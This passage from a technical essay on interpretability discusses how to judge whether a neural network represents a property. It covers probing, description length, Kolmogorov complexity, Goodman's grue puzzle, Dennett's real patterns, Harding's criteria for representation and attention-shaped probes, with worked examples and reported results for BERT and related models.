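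These results show that the models do not use the relations to answer this question in this format, though they might use them for something else, such as predicting the next coordinate in a sketch. A little training also closed most of the gap. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on 400 labelled pairs using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The models' own answers then scored between 0.637 and 0.699, while classifiers trained on the same pairs using only the sketches' numbers scored at most 0.484. LoRA may have changed the states as well as how the models use them, but the models could evidently learn the task from much less data than a classifier starting from the raw numbers.

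### Predicting what fine-tuning will use

If networks easily learn to use decodable information during training, ease of decoding should predict which features a network relies on. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this with description length in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned networks to classify sentences when two features could explain the labels. The *target* feature always gives the right answer, while the *spurious* feature usually occurs with it but can mislead.

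In one dataset, for example, a sentence is grammatical if its verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the spurious feature in place. Without such counterexamples, a network could use either feature and fit its training data perfectly.

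Lovering and colleagues measured the online code length of each feature before this fine-tuning and divided the spurious feature's length by the target's. A high ratio means the target is relatively easy to extract. They then fine-tuned the networks on data containing 0 to 50 per cent counterexamples and recorded the smallest percentage at which a network classified almost perfectly.

The first experiment used a small network and sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features had similar code lengths (0.36 and 0.29 kilobits), and the network learned the right rule even when only 0.1 per cent of the data contradicted the spurious one. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the target's code length was 398 kilobits, and the network failed even when a large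 share of the data contradicted the spurious rule.

The same pattern held for English sentences. Across 20 pairs of features, networks tended to need fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable relative to its rival. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For some pairs with high ratios, T5 learned the right rule with no counterexamples. The target's code length alone was a much poorer predictor, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.48.

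Reinforcement learning fine-tuning, which trains language models on rewards for their outputs, also favors features that are easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found this on sentiment and toxicity tasks. In GPT-2, the target feature's code ranged from less than a fifth to about five times the length of the spurious feature's code.

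This is the best evidence that description length is related to use, but it has two limits. Lovering and colleagues measured code length while training all the network's weights to detect each feature, so they measured how easily the network could learn the feature rather than how easily a probe could decode it from fixed states. Since they were predicting what the same network would learn in a similar task, some of the correlation is to be expected. They also acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes use. Showing that would require making a feature easier to extract, changing nothing else, and checking whether the network came to rely on it.

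Their result also applies only to features that help with the task. In their experiments both features predicted the label, so either could help, and the networks tended to adopt the easier one. Phrase boundaries offered no comparable help to BERT's last layer in predicting a word it could already see. When a property would help with a network's task, a short description length is therefore a good reason to suspect that the network uses it, and to test that property first. If an intervention then shows no effect, the network could still be using the property in a form that the intervention did not remove.

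## Is the choice of decoder class arbitrary?

Probes, code lengths and erasure experiments all depend on a class of decoders that a researcher chose. If no choice is better justified than any other, the line between representing a property and merely correlating with it is arbitrary too. Three separate arguments for that conclusion are based on the size of the class, the coordinates in which its members look simple, and the language in which their descriptions are short.

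### A ladder of classes

For the usual classification probes, usable information can only rise as the decoder class grows, and it equals the mutual information once the class contains every function. On the way it can take any number of intermediate values. Suppose a state consists of six independent fair bits, $a$ to $f$, and the property has three parts:

$$T = (a,\;\; b \text{ XOR } c,\;\; d \text{ XOR } e \text{ XOR } f)$$

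The state determines all three, so the mutual information is 3 bits. Each decoder computes its scores as weighted sums of products of the state's bits, with a limit on how many bits each product can include.

| Most bits in one product | Usable information |
|---|---|
| 0 (constant scores) | 0 bits |
| 1 (linear scores) | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits |

A linear decoder recovers $a$ but gets no information about the other two parts. Adding products of two bits as inputs lets it recover the second part, as in the earlier XOR example, and adding products of three lets it recover the last. With a longer state, we could extend this sequence of decoder classes as far as we like.

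The theory of usable information gives no reason to prefer one of the four decoder classes over another. Its only substantive condition on a class is optional ignorance, which all four meet. Xu and colleagues reasonably count it as an advantage that their measure makes assumptions about the observer explicit, but those assumptions still need to be justified.

Learning theory does show that there must be some limit. By a theorem that Leslie Valiant published in 1984, if a class contains $|\mathcal{H}|$ yes-or-no decoders and one of them is perfect, then

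$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

labelled examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every decoder that fits them all has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on new ones. For 95 per cent accuracy with 99 per cent confidence, decoders with 1,000-bit descriptions need about 14,000 examples and decoders with 10,000-bit descriptions about 139,000. With no limit on the class, no number of examples would do. But this ties the limit to how many labels a researcher can afford, which is not a fact about the network.

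### Linear in which coordinates?

Even a fixed class can look simple or complicated depending on how we write down the state. Let $g$ be any invertible recoding, and let $\mathcal{V} \circ g^{-1}$ be the class of decoders that first undo the recoding and then apply a decoder from $\mathcal{V}$. Then

$$I_{\mathcal{V} \circ g^{-1}}(g(R) \to T) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T),$$

because every decoder $f$ that reads $r$ has a counterpart, $f \circ g^{-1}$, that gives the same answer when it reads $g(r)$. A recoding may change what linear decoders find, but a matching change of class always restores the old result.

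The two-bit state from the second section shows this. Linear decoders extract no information about $c = a$ XOR $b$ from the state $(a, b)$. Recoding the state as $(a, c)$ loses no information, because $b = a$ XOR $c$.

| Property | Linear information in $(a, b)$ | Linear information in $(a, c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $b$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $c$ | 0 bits | 1 bit |

To someone who starts from $(a, c)$, $b$ is the complicated property, and a probe that recovers $b$ from that state seems to be doing the computation for the network. There are 24 ways to assign the four cases to the four corners of a square. Linear decoders cannot read $a$ in eight of them, $b$ in another eight, and $c$ in the remaining eight.

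Linear decoders are partly protected against this. If the recoding is linear, the matching class is again the class of linear decoders, so rotating, stretching or mixing the coordinates does not change linear usable information. The same is true of probes with hidden layers if their first-layer weights are unrestricted. Description length, however, can change even under a linear recoding. If one coordinate is divided by 100, a probe needs a weight 100 times as large, which a prior that allows only weights between −1 and 1 might rule out.

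However, linear maps are only a small fraction of the invertible ones, and anyone who accepts these recodings but rejects the one from $(a, b)$ to $(a, c)$ needs a reason. One possible reason is that a next layer built to read $(a, b)$ would malfunction on $(a, c)$.

### Short in which language?

Using description length still requires a choice of code, even though it seems to avoid choosing a decoder class. Every decoder is allowed, and the code determines how heavily the complicated ones are penalized. Grünwald and Roos explain that in the Bayesian version, the user has to supply a prior over the parameters. In the version they consider perhaps the most fundamental, the user supplies a *luckiness function*, which gives some parameter values more weight than others. Rissanen thought that giving all values equal weight was the purest form of the principle, but the formula is then usually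 undefined for outcomes without an upper or lower bound, even for a normal distribution with an unknown mean.

The choice of prior matters little for a decoder with one parameter. Suppose twenty labels in a row are all "noun". A code that starts from a uniform prior on the frequency of nouns needs 4.4 bits for them, and a code based on Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, needs 3.0. The choice can matter much more for a neural probe, which has far more parameters. Voita and Titov's main probe had about two million weights, so a prior that added a tenth of a bit per weight would lengthen the code by 200 kilobits, more than twice the length of their variational code for real tags at ELMo's first layer.

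Kolmogorov complexity is the most ambitious attempt to remove this dependence. Fix a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program. The complexity $K_U(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $x$ and stop. For probing, the relevant quantity would be $K_U(T \mid R)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs all the labels when given all the states. The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of computer can matter. For any two universal computers there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

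$$|K_{U_1}(x) - K_{U_2}(x)| \le C.$$

To prove it, take the shortest program for $x$ on $U_2$ and prepend an interpreter, a program that makes $U_1$ imitate $U_2$. $U_1$ then outputs $x$, so $K_{U_1}(x)$ exceeds $K_{U_2}(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the machines swapped, and neither interpreter depends on $x$.

A constant becomes negligible per label as a dataset grows, but it may still matter on a dataset of fixed size. A difference between two layers is guaranteed to keep its sign on another computer only if it exceeds the combined length of the two interpreters. In Voita and Titov's variational code, ELMo's first two layers above the word vectors differed by 18 kilobits, or about 2,250 characters of program text. If those code lengths were Kolmogorov complexities, the sign would not be guaranteed when the two interpreters together were longer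 than that.

The constant can also be arbitrarily large. For any set of labels, however random, one can build a computer that prints them when its program is the single digit 0. When a program starts with 1, the computer ignores that digit and runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. This makes it universal, so the theorem applies to it, yet the random labels have a complexity of one bit on this computer.

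Dropping the decoder class also removes any limit on running time. If a random network gives every sentence a different state, a short program can rebuild the network from its random seed, try sentences one by one until the states match, and then label the sentence it finds. The program is too slow to use in practice, but $K_U$ measures only its length, so it brings back the false positive that usable information was meant to prevent.

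The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem for ordinary language in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before 2030 and green afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The first seems simpler only to people who already have the word "green". A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards.

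This is the two-bit table in another form. If $a$ records whether 2030 has arrived and $b$ records whether an object is blue, then $c$ records whether it is bleen. Disc colour and disc owner in Othello-GPT are related in the same way, which is why changing the labels could turn a poor linear probe into an excellent one.

### Limits that many definitions share

Some limits on computation are much less sensitive to such choices. The most important is *polynomial time*, which allows a number of steps up to some fixed power of the input's length. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few basic functions and rules for combining them, without mentioning computers or running times. The functions that can be built this way are exactly the polynomial-time functions. Logicians later defined the same class in other ways. Because these independent definitions agree, the class is unlikely to be an artefact of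 one person's notation.

In 2011, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this kind of limit to challenge an argument about waterfalls, made in different versions by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Suppose a waterfall can start in any of $n$ states, and each leads to a different final state. An observer can label each starting state with a chess position and each final state with a good move in that position. Under these labels the waterfall plays chess, and other labels would make it do something else. Searle concluded that what a system computes depends on the observer.

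Aaronson replies that a player using the waterfall would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into a starting state and another to turn the final state into a move. He conjectures that a program could use these procedures without the waterfall and play just as well, with similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, however people label its states.

Complexity theorists follow a related rule when they compare problems. They call a problem one of the hardest of its kind if an efficient procedure can turn every other problem of that kind into it. If all the problems have polynomial-time solutions and the procedure may also take polynomial time, this test can't separate harder problems from easier ones, because the procedure can solve the original problem itself. Theorists therefore restrict the procedure to a weaker kind of computation, usually one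 with very little memory.

Under this rule, a decoder used for probing should be too weak to compute the property without the network's help. This is a better way to choose a decoder class than habit, and it can favour a larger class than habit would. For example, a probe with one hidden layer could predict the state of an Othello board from a trained network but not from a random one, so it was evidently not computing the board by itself. The rule is less useful for part of speech, because even a linear probe can get most of the answers from word identity alone.

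The rule still only limits how powerful the decoder can be, and doesn't determine which class to use within that limit. The limit also depends on how the input would be encoded if the decoder received it without the network. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but not if the number is given as a list of its prime factors. Aaronson accepts that any claim about difficulty presupposes a reasonable encoding. For a language model, characters, token numbers and trained word vectors are all plausible choices.

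Polynomial time is too loose a limit on decoders for probing. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always produce different states, and they gave an algorithm for recovering the prompt. Each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the algorithm can work from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the state. The number of trials grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. A polynomial-time decoder with access to the weights can therefore recover the text and parse it, even if the weights are random.

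Such limits are also difficult to apply to a single network, because they describe how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and a given network has a fixed size. Perfect chess on an ordinary board might take $10^{60}$ steps, but that number is a constant, so it is technically within polynomial time. To describe growth, we have to treat the case as one of a family, and the same case belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is a hard kind of question if the family is all large numbers and a trivial one if the family is numbers ending in 0. Aaronson answers that such huge constants are rare in practice, which is a reasonable defence of the theory but does not help us choose a probe for ELMo.

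In discussing Goodman's puzzle, Aaronson argues that vocabulary hardly matters in the long run between two sufficiently expressive languages, because a speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and use the definition from then on. On this view, grue is a problem for small cases. But Aaronson makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express. For example, a language that can only list combinations of bits joined by "or" needs 524,288 combinations to state that an odd number of twenty bits are ones, whereas a language with XOR needs nineteen XORs. Decoder classes fall under this exception because some can express functions that others cannot. A linear decoder, for instance, cannot define XOR.

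### Compression as a mark of real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made compression the test of whether a pattern exists. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces vertical bars, and random errors then change some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and list the exceptions. The exceptions take about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, and about 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

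Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. Rewriting the dots as hexadecimal digits would hide the bars from a human reader, but they would still be there, and a creature with different senses might notice them at once.

Dennett also anticipated the trick of giving each picture a name and sending only the name. He replied that a general system of names for all possible 900-dot pictures needs 900 bits for some of them. This does not fully solve the problem, because a system could use the code 0 for one favourite picture and a 1 followed by the full list for every other. That system would be completely general and would add only one bit to the code for each other picture, yet it would make the favourite a real pattern even if its dots were random.

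Researchers can address this problem by fixing the language before looking at the data. Finzi and colleagues review an argument that, in any language chosen in advance, fewer than one in $2^k$ random strings has a description $k$ bits shorter than the string. A saving of 10 bits would therefore occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand random strings. This is a good answer to the suspicion that a researcher can find whatever pattern the chosen code favours. If a researcher fixes the probe's code beforehand and saves thousands of bits on new labels, the saving is not due to chance.

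The saving in description length, however, establishes only a correlation. Part-of-speech labels also compress well given the states of a random network, so the pattern is real there too. Dennett allows several real patterns in the same data, and the test was not meant to identify which one a system represents.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that the test cannot separate real patterns from unreal ones either. Any set of measurements can be divided into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Oceanographers, for example, divide measurements of sea level in several ways. A simple ellipsoid, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, reflects the Earth's rotation. Hills and valleys of up to 150 metres reflect uneven gravity, and differences of a fraction of a metre reflect tides, winds and currents. More complicated patterns leave smaller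 remainders, and each pattern has its own cause. McAllister concludes that if any pattern in the data is real, all of them are.

The example supports the weaker conclusion that no single trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is correct. The stronger conclusion depends on McAllister's rule that we may not appeal to prior knowledge of which structures exist. That rule makes sense when patterns in data are our only evidence about the world. But researchers can read every weight in a neural network and change any of its states, so they have evidence beyond those patterns.

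Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes a criterion for comparing rival claims about what a physical system computes. An interpretation consists of one function that translates the system's states into states of an abstract machine and another that translates the machine's inputs into interventions on the system. The interpretation must also be right about what would have happened with other inputs. Among interpretations that qualify, those with lower Kolmogorov complexity are better. Interpreting a waterfall as a chess player would require an enormous table of states and moves, so that interpretation would rank very low.

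A probe supplies only the first of these two functions. To supply the second, a researcher would have to edit the state and predict the result, as Csordás and colleagues did with onion representations. So the criterion rightly requires more than decodability.

Its measure of simplicity is less decisive. Millhouse (2018), in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, notes that changing the reference computer can change the length of the shortest program by up to a constant. A table with millions of entries remains a bad interpretation on any sensible computer. But "black" and "mine" differ by only one XOR, which is well within the constant. The criterion also gives degrees rather than a yes-or-no answer, and Millhouse considered adding a threshold but did not endorse one.

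### How quickly a system can use the information

Another proposal uses speed instead of length. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in 1990 that whether information is explicit depends less on the structure that stores it than on how quickly a system can retrieve and use it. The expression "the fifth root of 3125" and the numeral "5" refer to the same number, but the expression is less explicit because a reader usually has to calculate its value. For someone who has memorised the powers of five, the two are almost equally explicit.

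Steiner (2005) sets out Kirsh's conditions in *Mental Explicitness*. A system must be able to separate the symbols easily, identify each one trivially, and read it in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with problem size. What a symbol explicitly encodes then depends on the processes it activates in constant time.

This condition separates some decoders well. A decoder that recovers a prompt token by token takes longer for longer prompts, so the text is not explicit in the states. In an onion representation, the first token is explicit and the ninth is not, because a decoder has to remove the eight before it. But the condition does not distinguish between the two most common probes. A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both take a fixed number of steps on parallel hardware, so both XOR and its two inputs would count as explicit. Applied strictly, the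 condition would also exclude nearly every English sentence, because longer sentences take longer to understand.

Steiner objects that Kirsh's approach confuses a feature of the stored information with an ability of whatever uses it. Some parts of the brain may hold information that drives behaviour but is available to only one specialised process, and Steiner thinks this information should still count as explicit. Steiner also wants to distinguish information that a system could retrieve from information that is active now. Steiner's alternative definition requires a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content. This avoids mentioning speed but relies on the notion of function, which philosophers had already failed to agree on.

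Kirsh could accept that explicitness depends on the user. One creature may immediately understand a numeral that another has to work out, but the time each takes is objective. A researcher who adopts this view still has to say which creature matters.

### Reporting the whole curve

Researchers may not need to choose a single decoder class. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposes training many probes, plotting the accuracy of each against its complexity, and keeping only those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These form the *Pareto frontier*, a curve showing the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. Researchers can then compare two networks by comparing their curves.

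We can use the ladder from earlier in this section to show what such curves can settle, by comparing the raw six-bit state with two other representations. One stores the three parts of the property as separate bits, and the other stores only the first two parts.

| Most bits in one product | Raw state | All three parts stored | First two parts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
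| 1 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |

The state that stores all three parts is never worse than the raw state and sometimes better, so we can say the property is easier to decode from it without choosing a decoder class. We can't rank the raw state and the state that stores two parts this way, because their curves cross. Reporting both curves describes the difference exactly, while a single number would hide it.

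Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues also summarised each curve by the area under it. This reintroduces a choice of scale for the complexity axis, because stretching the axis changes the area, though not whether one curve lies above another. By this measure, context-free fastText vectors seemed to encode more grammar than BERT's states on simple labelling tasks, which the researchers took as a sign that the tasks were too easy. When they trained probes to recover whole syntax trees instead, BERT's states scored much higher.

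The curve also doesn't settle how to order the classes. One way is to count how many bits a decoder multiplies, but that count depends on the choice of coordinates. If we recoded the raw state reversibly so that $b$ XOR $c$ and $d$ XOR $e$ XOR $f$ became two of its six coordinates, a decoder on the second row could read the whole property. A curve therefore answers the objection from the ladder but not the one from coordinates. It also has no threshold, so it can support the claim that a property is easier to decode in one place than in another, but not the claim that the property is represented in either place.

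### Relative to an observer, but not therefore arbitrary

Usable information is defined relative to an observer. Critics often conflate this with the separate charge that the choice of observer is arbitrary.

The amount of usable information in a network's state depends on the decoder class, but once someone has named the class, the network and the distribution of inputs fix the answer. "0 bits for linear decoders" and "1 bit for decoders with one hidden unit" can both be true of the same state, just as a passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the track.

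The comparison with temperature is imperfect because different decoder classes measure different quantities. A formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but no formula converts linear usable information into the amount available to a larger class. Solubility is a closer comparison. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and both facts are objective. Calling something "soluble" without naming a liquid makes sense only because people usually mean water, and they have good reasons to care about water.

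*Computation in Context* (2024) holds that a physical system computes something only relative to a scheme for labelling its states, but that there can be good reasons to choose one scheme over another. The choice of decoder class can be justified in the same way. Cryptographers limit eavesdroppers to polynomial time because real eavesdroppers cannot do more. An engineer who plans to monitor a model with a linear probe has an equally good reason to measure linear usable information, because the probe is the decoder the engineer will use.

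None of the three arguments for arbitrariness undermines claims of that kind. They do count against calling a state a representation without saying which decoders it is a representation for, when the decoder class was chosen only because linear probes are customary. A claim about what the network itself represents needs a decoder that is part of the network, and the obvious candidates are the later layers that receive the state.

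## Can the network's own later layers fix the decoder class?

If the network's later layers determine which decoders count, the researcher no longer chooses the decoder class. A property would then be usable if those layers could extract it from the state, regardless of what a linear probe or any other outside decoder can do. The difficulty is the word "could", because a layer could do many things that it does not do.

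### Linear decoding in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem before anyone probed a language model. They often fit a linear classifier to recorded brain activity and conclude that a region represents whatever the classifier predicts. Baker and colleagues give two reasons for preferring linear classifiers: more complex decoders can need impractical amounts of data, and a linear one may approximate what the next brain area can decode.

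J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein objected in 2019 that a researcher may be able to decode information that the brain cannot. A classifier learns from the experimenter's labels and reads every recorded location at once, and perhaps no brain area does either. Linear classifiers can also be too weak, because single neurons can compute non-linear functions. In another respect they are too powerful, because they do equally well if the whole pattern of activity is rotated. A real brain area might not, since neurons have sparse connections.

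Baker and colleagues distinguish three uses of the word "representation", which they call levels. The fusiform face area, a brain region, illustrates all three.

| Level | What it requires of a state | Evidence from the face area |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It depends statistically on the property | Activity varies with whether a face is in view |
| Usability | The information is relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both | A linear classifier can tell faces from other objects using brain scans |
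| Actual use | It has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour | Electrical stimulation makes people see face-like images, and damage impairs face recognition |

They do not regard the third level as more correct than the others. Someone building a robotic arm that a patient controls by thought needs only the second level, since the best signal might track intended movements without driving any muscle. The third level also does not settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades that certain neurons in a frog's brain respond to moving dark spots and trigger its attempts to catch prey, but they still debate what those neurons' signals represent.

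On this account, usability is always relative to a user, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the second level cannot settle disagreements about which decoder is appropriate. Moving to the third level seems to help, because we can then see which information the network itself uses.

### Harding's three criteria

The most detailed attempt to turn this idea into a test for language models comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. On Harding's account, the states that a network produces over the inputs of some task represent a property if they meet three criteria:

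- *Information*: the states carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: a state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of a particular input.

Harding offers these as conditions that most philosophical theories of representation would include, not as a complete definition. The first is easy to meet because it requires only a probe whose loss on new inputs is below some threshold, so a random network that preserves the sentence could pass. It is therefore mostly the second criterion that has to distinguish representing a property from merely preserving information about it.

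To test whether a network uses the information that a state carries about a property, a researcher should reduce that information, leave everything else in the state alone, and see whether the output gets worse. But the amount of information in a single state depends on how one decodes it, and the relevant decoder is the downstream system. Researchers can read every weight in that system and still not know how it handles grammatical number, because no part of it outputs a label such as "plural". Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for the ways the downstream system could plausibly decode the property.

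Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of proxies for a property. Harding suggests two constraints on it:

- *Linearity*: every proxy is a linear classifier.
- *Size*: no proxy in the set is larger than another of the same type that does at least as well.

For a proxy $g$ and a state $r$, let $H(g(r))$ be the entropy of the proxy's answer, which measures how unsure it is. A change $a$ to the state counts as removing information about the property only if

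$$H\big(g(a(r))\big) > H\big(g(r)\big) \quad \text{for every successful } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

If a proxy gives "singular" a probability of 0.99, its answer has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Changing the state so that the probability falls to 0.5 raises the entropy to 1 bit and meets the condition for this proxy. Lowering the probability to 0.01 does not, because the proxy then gives the opposite answer a probability of 0.99 and the entropy is again 0.08 bits.

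The condition covers every proxy because a network may store a property more than once. Suppose two components of a state both record whether the subject is plural, and a researcher finds and deletes only the first. A probe that reads the first component would fail, but a later layer that reads the second would work as before, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not use grammatical number. A second condition requires proxies for every other property to give almost the same outputs as before. Otherwise, the damage might come from something else that the change removed, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does use number.

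The output must also get worse in a way that fits the removed property. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its predictions have become worse, but its choice between singular and plural has not changed.

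The third criterion has a similar test. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state so that every proxy moves towards "noun". If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

### How much the researcher still decides

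Nobody can train every proxy, so Harding recommends training several and treating them as a sample. Harding calls the larger question of which probes belong in the set an open problem. Both constraints on the set, linearity and small size, are provisional. Linearity is clearly right when the downstream system is linear, but elsewhere it rests on evidence that networks tend to decode linearly. The size constraint comes from the practice of choosing probes. A network that isn't pushed to keep its decoder small might use a larger one than it needs, and the smallest successful probe would then be a poor proxy for it.

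The evidence also comes in degrees, depending on how many proxies the researcher tried and how well the intervention preserved other properties. Harding lets the threshold for calling something a representation depend on what the researcher wants to explain. This is reasonable for an experimental guideline, but it means the framework was never intended to set the threshold from facts about the network alone.

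A weak linear probe can still help find the layers where a property is easiest to extract, and so where an intervention is worth trying, even if the downstream system reads the property non-linearly. Harding distinguishes this more modest role from that of a proxy.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of this but objects to making representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from the station to a shopping centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. Claiming that a state represents a property only for one task explains less. Yetman considers four conditions together sufficient for representation, but does not insist that they are necessary: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and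 the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The first is almost the same as Harding's, and the last two develop the idea of use.

Yetman also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, because a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. These cases don't refute Harding's criterion, which requires only that errors be possible, but they show a gap in the test for errors, since correcting the map's side streets would not improve the highway driver's journey.

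Yetman's conditions are no more definite about the decoder class than Harding's. Yetman counts a system as able to exploit information if its behaviour "can be" conditioned on the state in a way that fits the state's content, but leaves readers to supply their own theory of what "can" means. For a neural network, that theory would have to specify which changes to the later layers are allowed.

### A probe with the form of the reader

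The architecture of the network offers one answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that receives the state. They applied this to the attention head, the part of a transformer that lets one position collect information from others. A head multiplies the states by two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and turns the results into weights:

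$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((K r_i) \cdot (Q r_j)\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big((K r_i) \cdot (Q r_{j'})\big)}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is large when the head links position $i$ strongly to position $j$. Pimentel and colleagues gave their probe the same formula with new matrices, which they trained to predict syntax trees. Each tree $t$ is a set of links between words, and its probability is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

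$$q(t \mid R) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in t} w_{ij}}{\sum_{t'} \prod_{(i,j) \in t'} w_{ij}}$$

The decoder class $\mathcal{V}$ consists of every distribution that some choice of $K$ and $Q$ produces. Using a deep network, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. These are the best results for the attention probe:

| Model | Best layer | Usable information | Share of the total |
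|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

The probe recovered far less from an untrained copy of BERT, so its success depended on how training had changed the states. Some earlier work used a more restricted probe, in which $K$ and $Q$ are forced to be the same matrix. That probe recovered only 23 bits at best, so researchers who used it had underestimated what an attention head could read.

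When Pimentel and colleagues put BERT's own attention weights into the formula, none of the heads produced anything close to a syntax tree. Each head might handle only a few grammatical relations, or the heads might not use syntax trees at all. The researchers therefore describe their measure as an upper limit on what a component extracts, and they do not know how far below that limit the true figure lies.

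The principle makes the choice of class much less arbitrary, because the form of an attention head is a fact about the network. But the class includes every possible setting of the head's matrices, not just the one the network has. A high score therefore shows what some head of the same design could read after training on parsed sentences. Restricting the class to the network's actual settings would not work either, because its heads output weights and vectors, and somebody would have to decide how to translate those into syntax trees.

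### Does the architecture force linear reading?

A stronger claim would be that transformers can pass on information only in a linear form. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue for a version of this. A transformer's last step multiplies the final state by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token, and attention heads also use a matrix to copy information from one position to another. Both are linear maps. Suppose that such a map reads a property from the state $r$ as a score $w \cdot r$, and that two inputs, $x$ and $y$, need the same score. Then

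$$w \cdot \big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = 0,$$

so their states can differ only at right angles to $w$. The direction $w$ therefore carries the property in the same way in every context.

This is correct, but the paper applies it only to "communicable" features, which by definition a linear map can recover. The theorem describes what follows if the network reads a property linearly, but doesn't show that it does. It also leaves out the attention weights, which depend on products of two states. The feedforward block of a transformer layer does begin with a linear map, but so does a probe with a hidden layer, which can compute XOR.

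The same paper's experiment is more informative. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do modular division, but replaced its linear last step with a small non-linear network. In some runs, the model reached about 95 per cent accuracy while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20 per cent. In others, the model arranged the numbers around a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Networks can therefore learn non-linear formats when the component that reads the state can decode them, though they don't always do so.

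Large language models store some properties in consistent directions. Saurez and colleagues took the direction of the word "France" and used it to recognise descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With five countries to choose from, the best attention head in Llama 3 8B was right 83 per cent of the time, without any training on the descriptions. Reporting only the best head inflates the result, but guessing would score about 20 per cent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored a causally active variable non-linearly. That supports linear probes as a first choice, but people have studied these models with mostly linear methods, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that such variables are stored linearly.

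### The class grows with distance from the output

The proposal works well at the last layer, where only one linear map remains, so linear probes have the right form. Earlier in the network, more layers remain, and together they can compute far more complicated functions.

Taking all of them as the decoder has an awkward consequence. Let $R_\ell$ be the states at layer $\ell$ at every position, and let $F$ be the function with which the network computes the next layer from them. Let $\mathcal{V}_\ell$ contain every decoder with the same form as the layers after $\ell$, ending in a softmax over the labels. If $f$ is a decoder for layer $\ell + 1$, then $\mathcal{V}_\ell$ contains a decoder that first copies the network's own next layer and then applies $f$. The earlier layer can therefore never do worse:

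$$I_{\mathcal{V}_\ell}(R_\ell \to T) \;\ge\; I_{\mathcal{V}_{\ell+1}}(R_{\ell+1} \to T)$$

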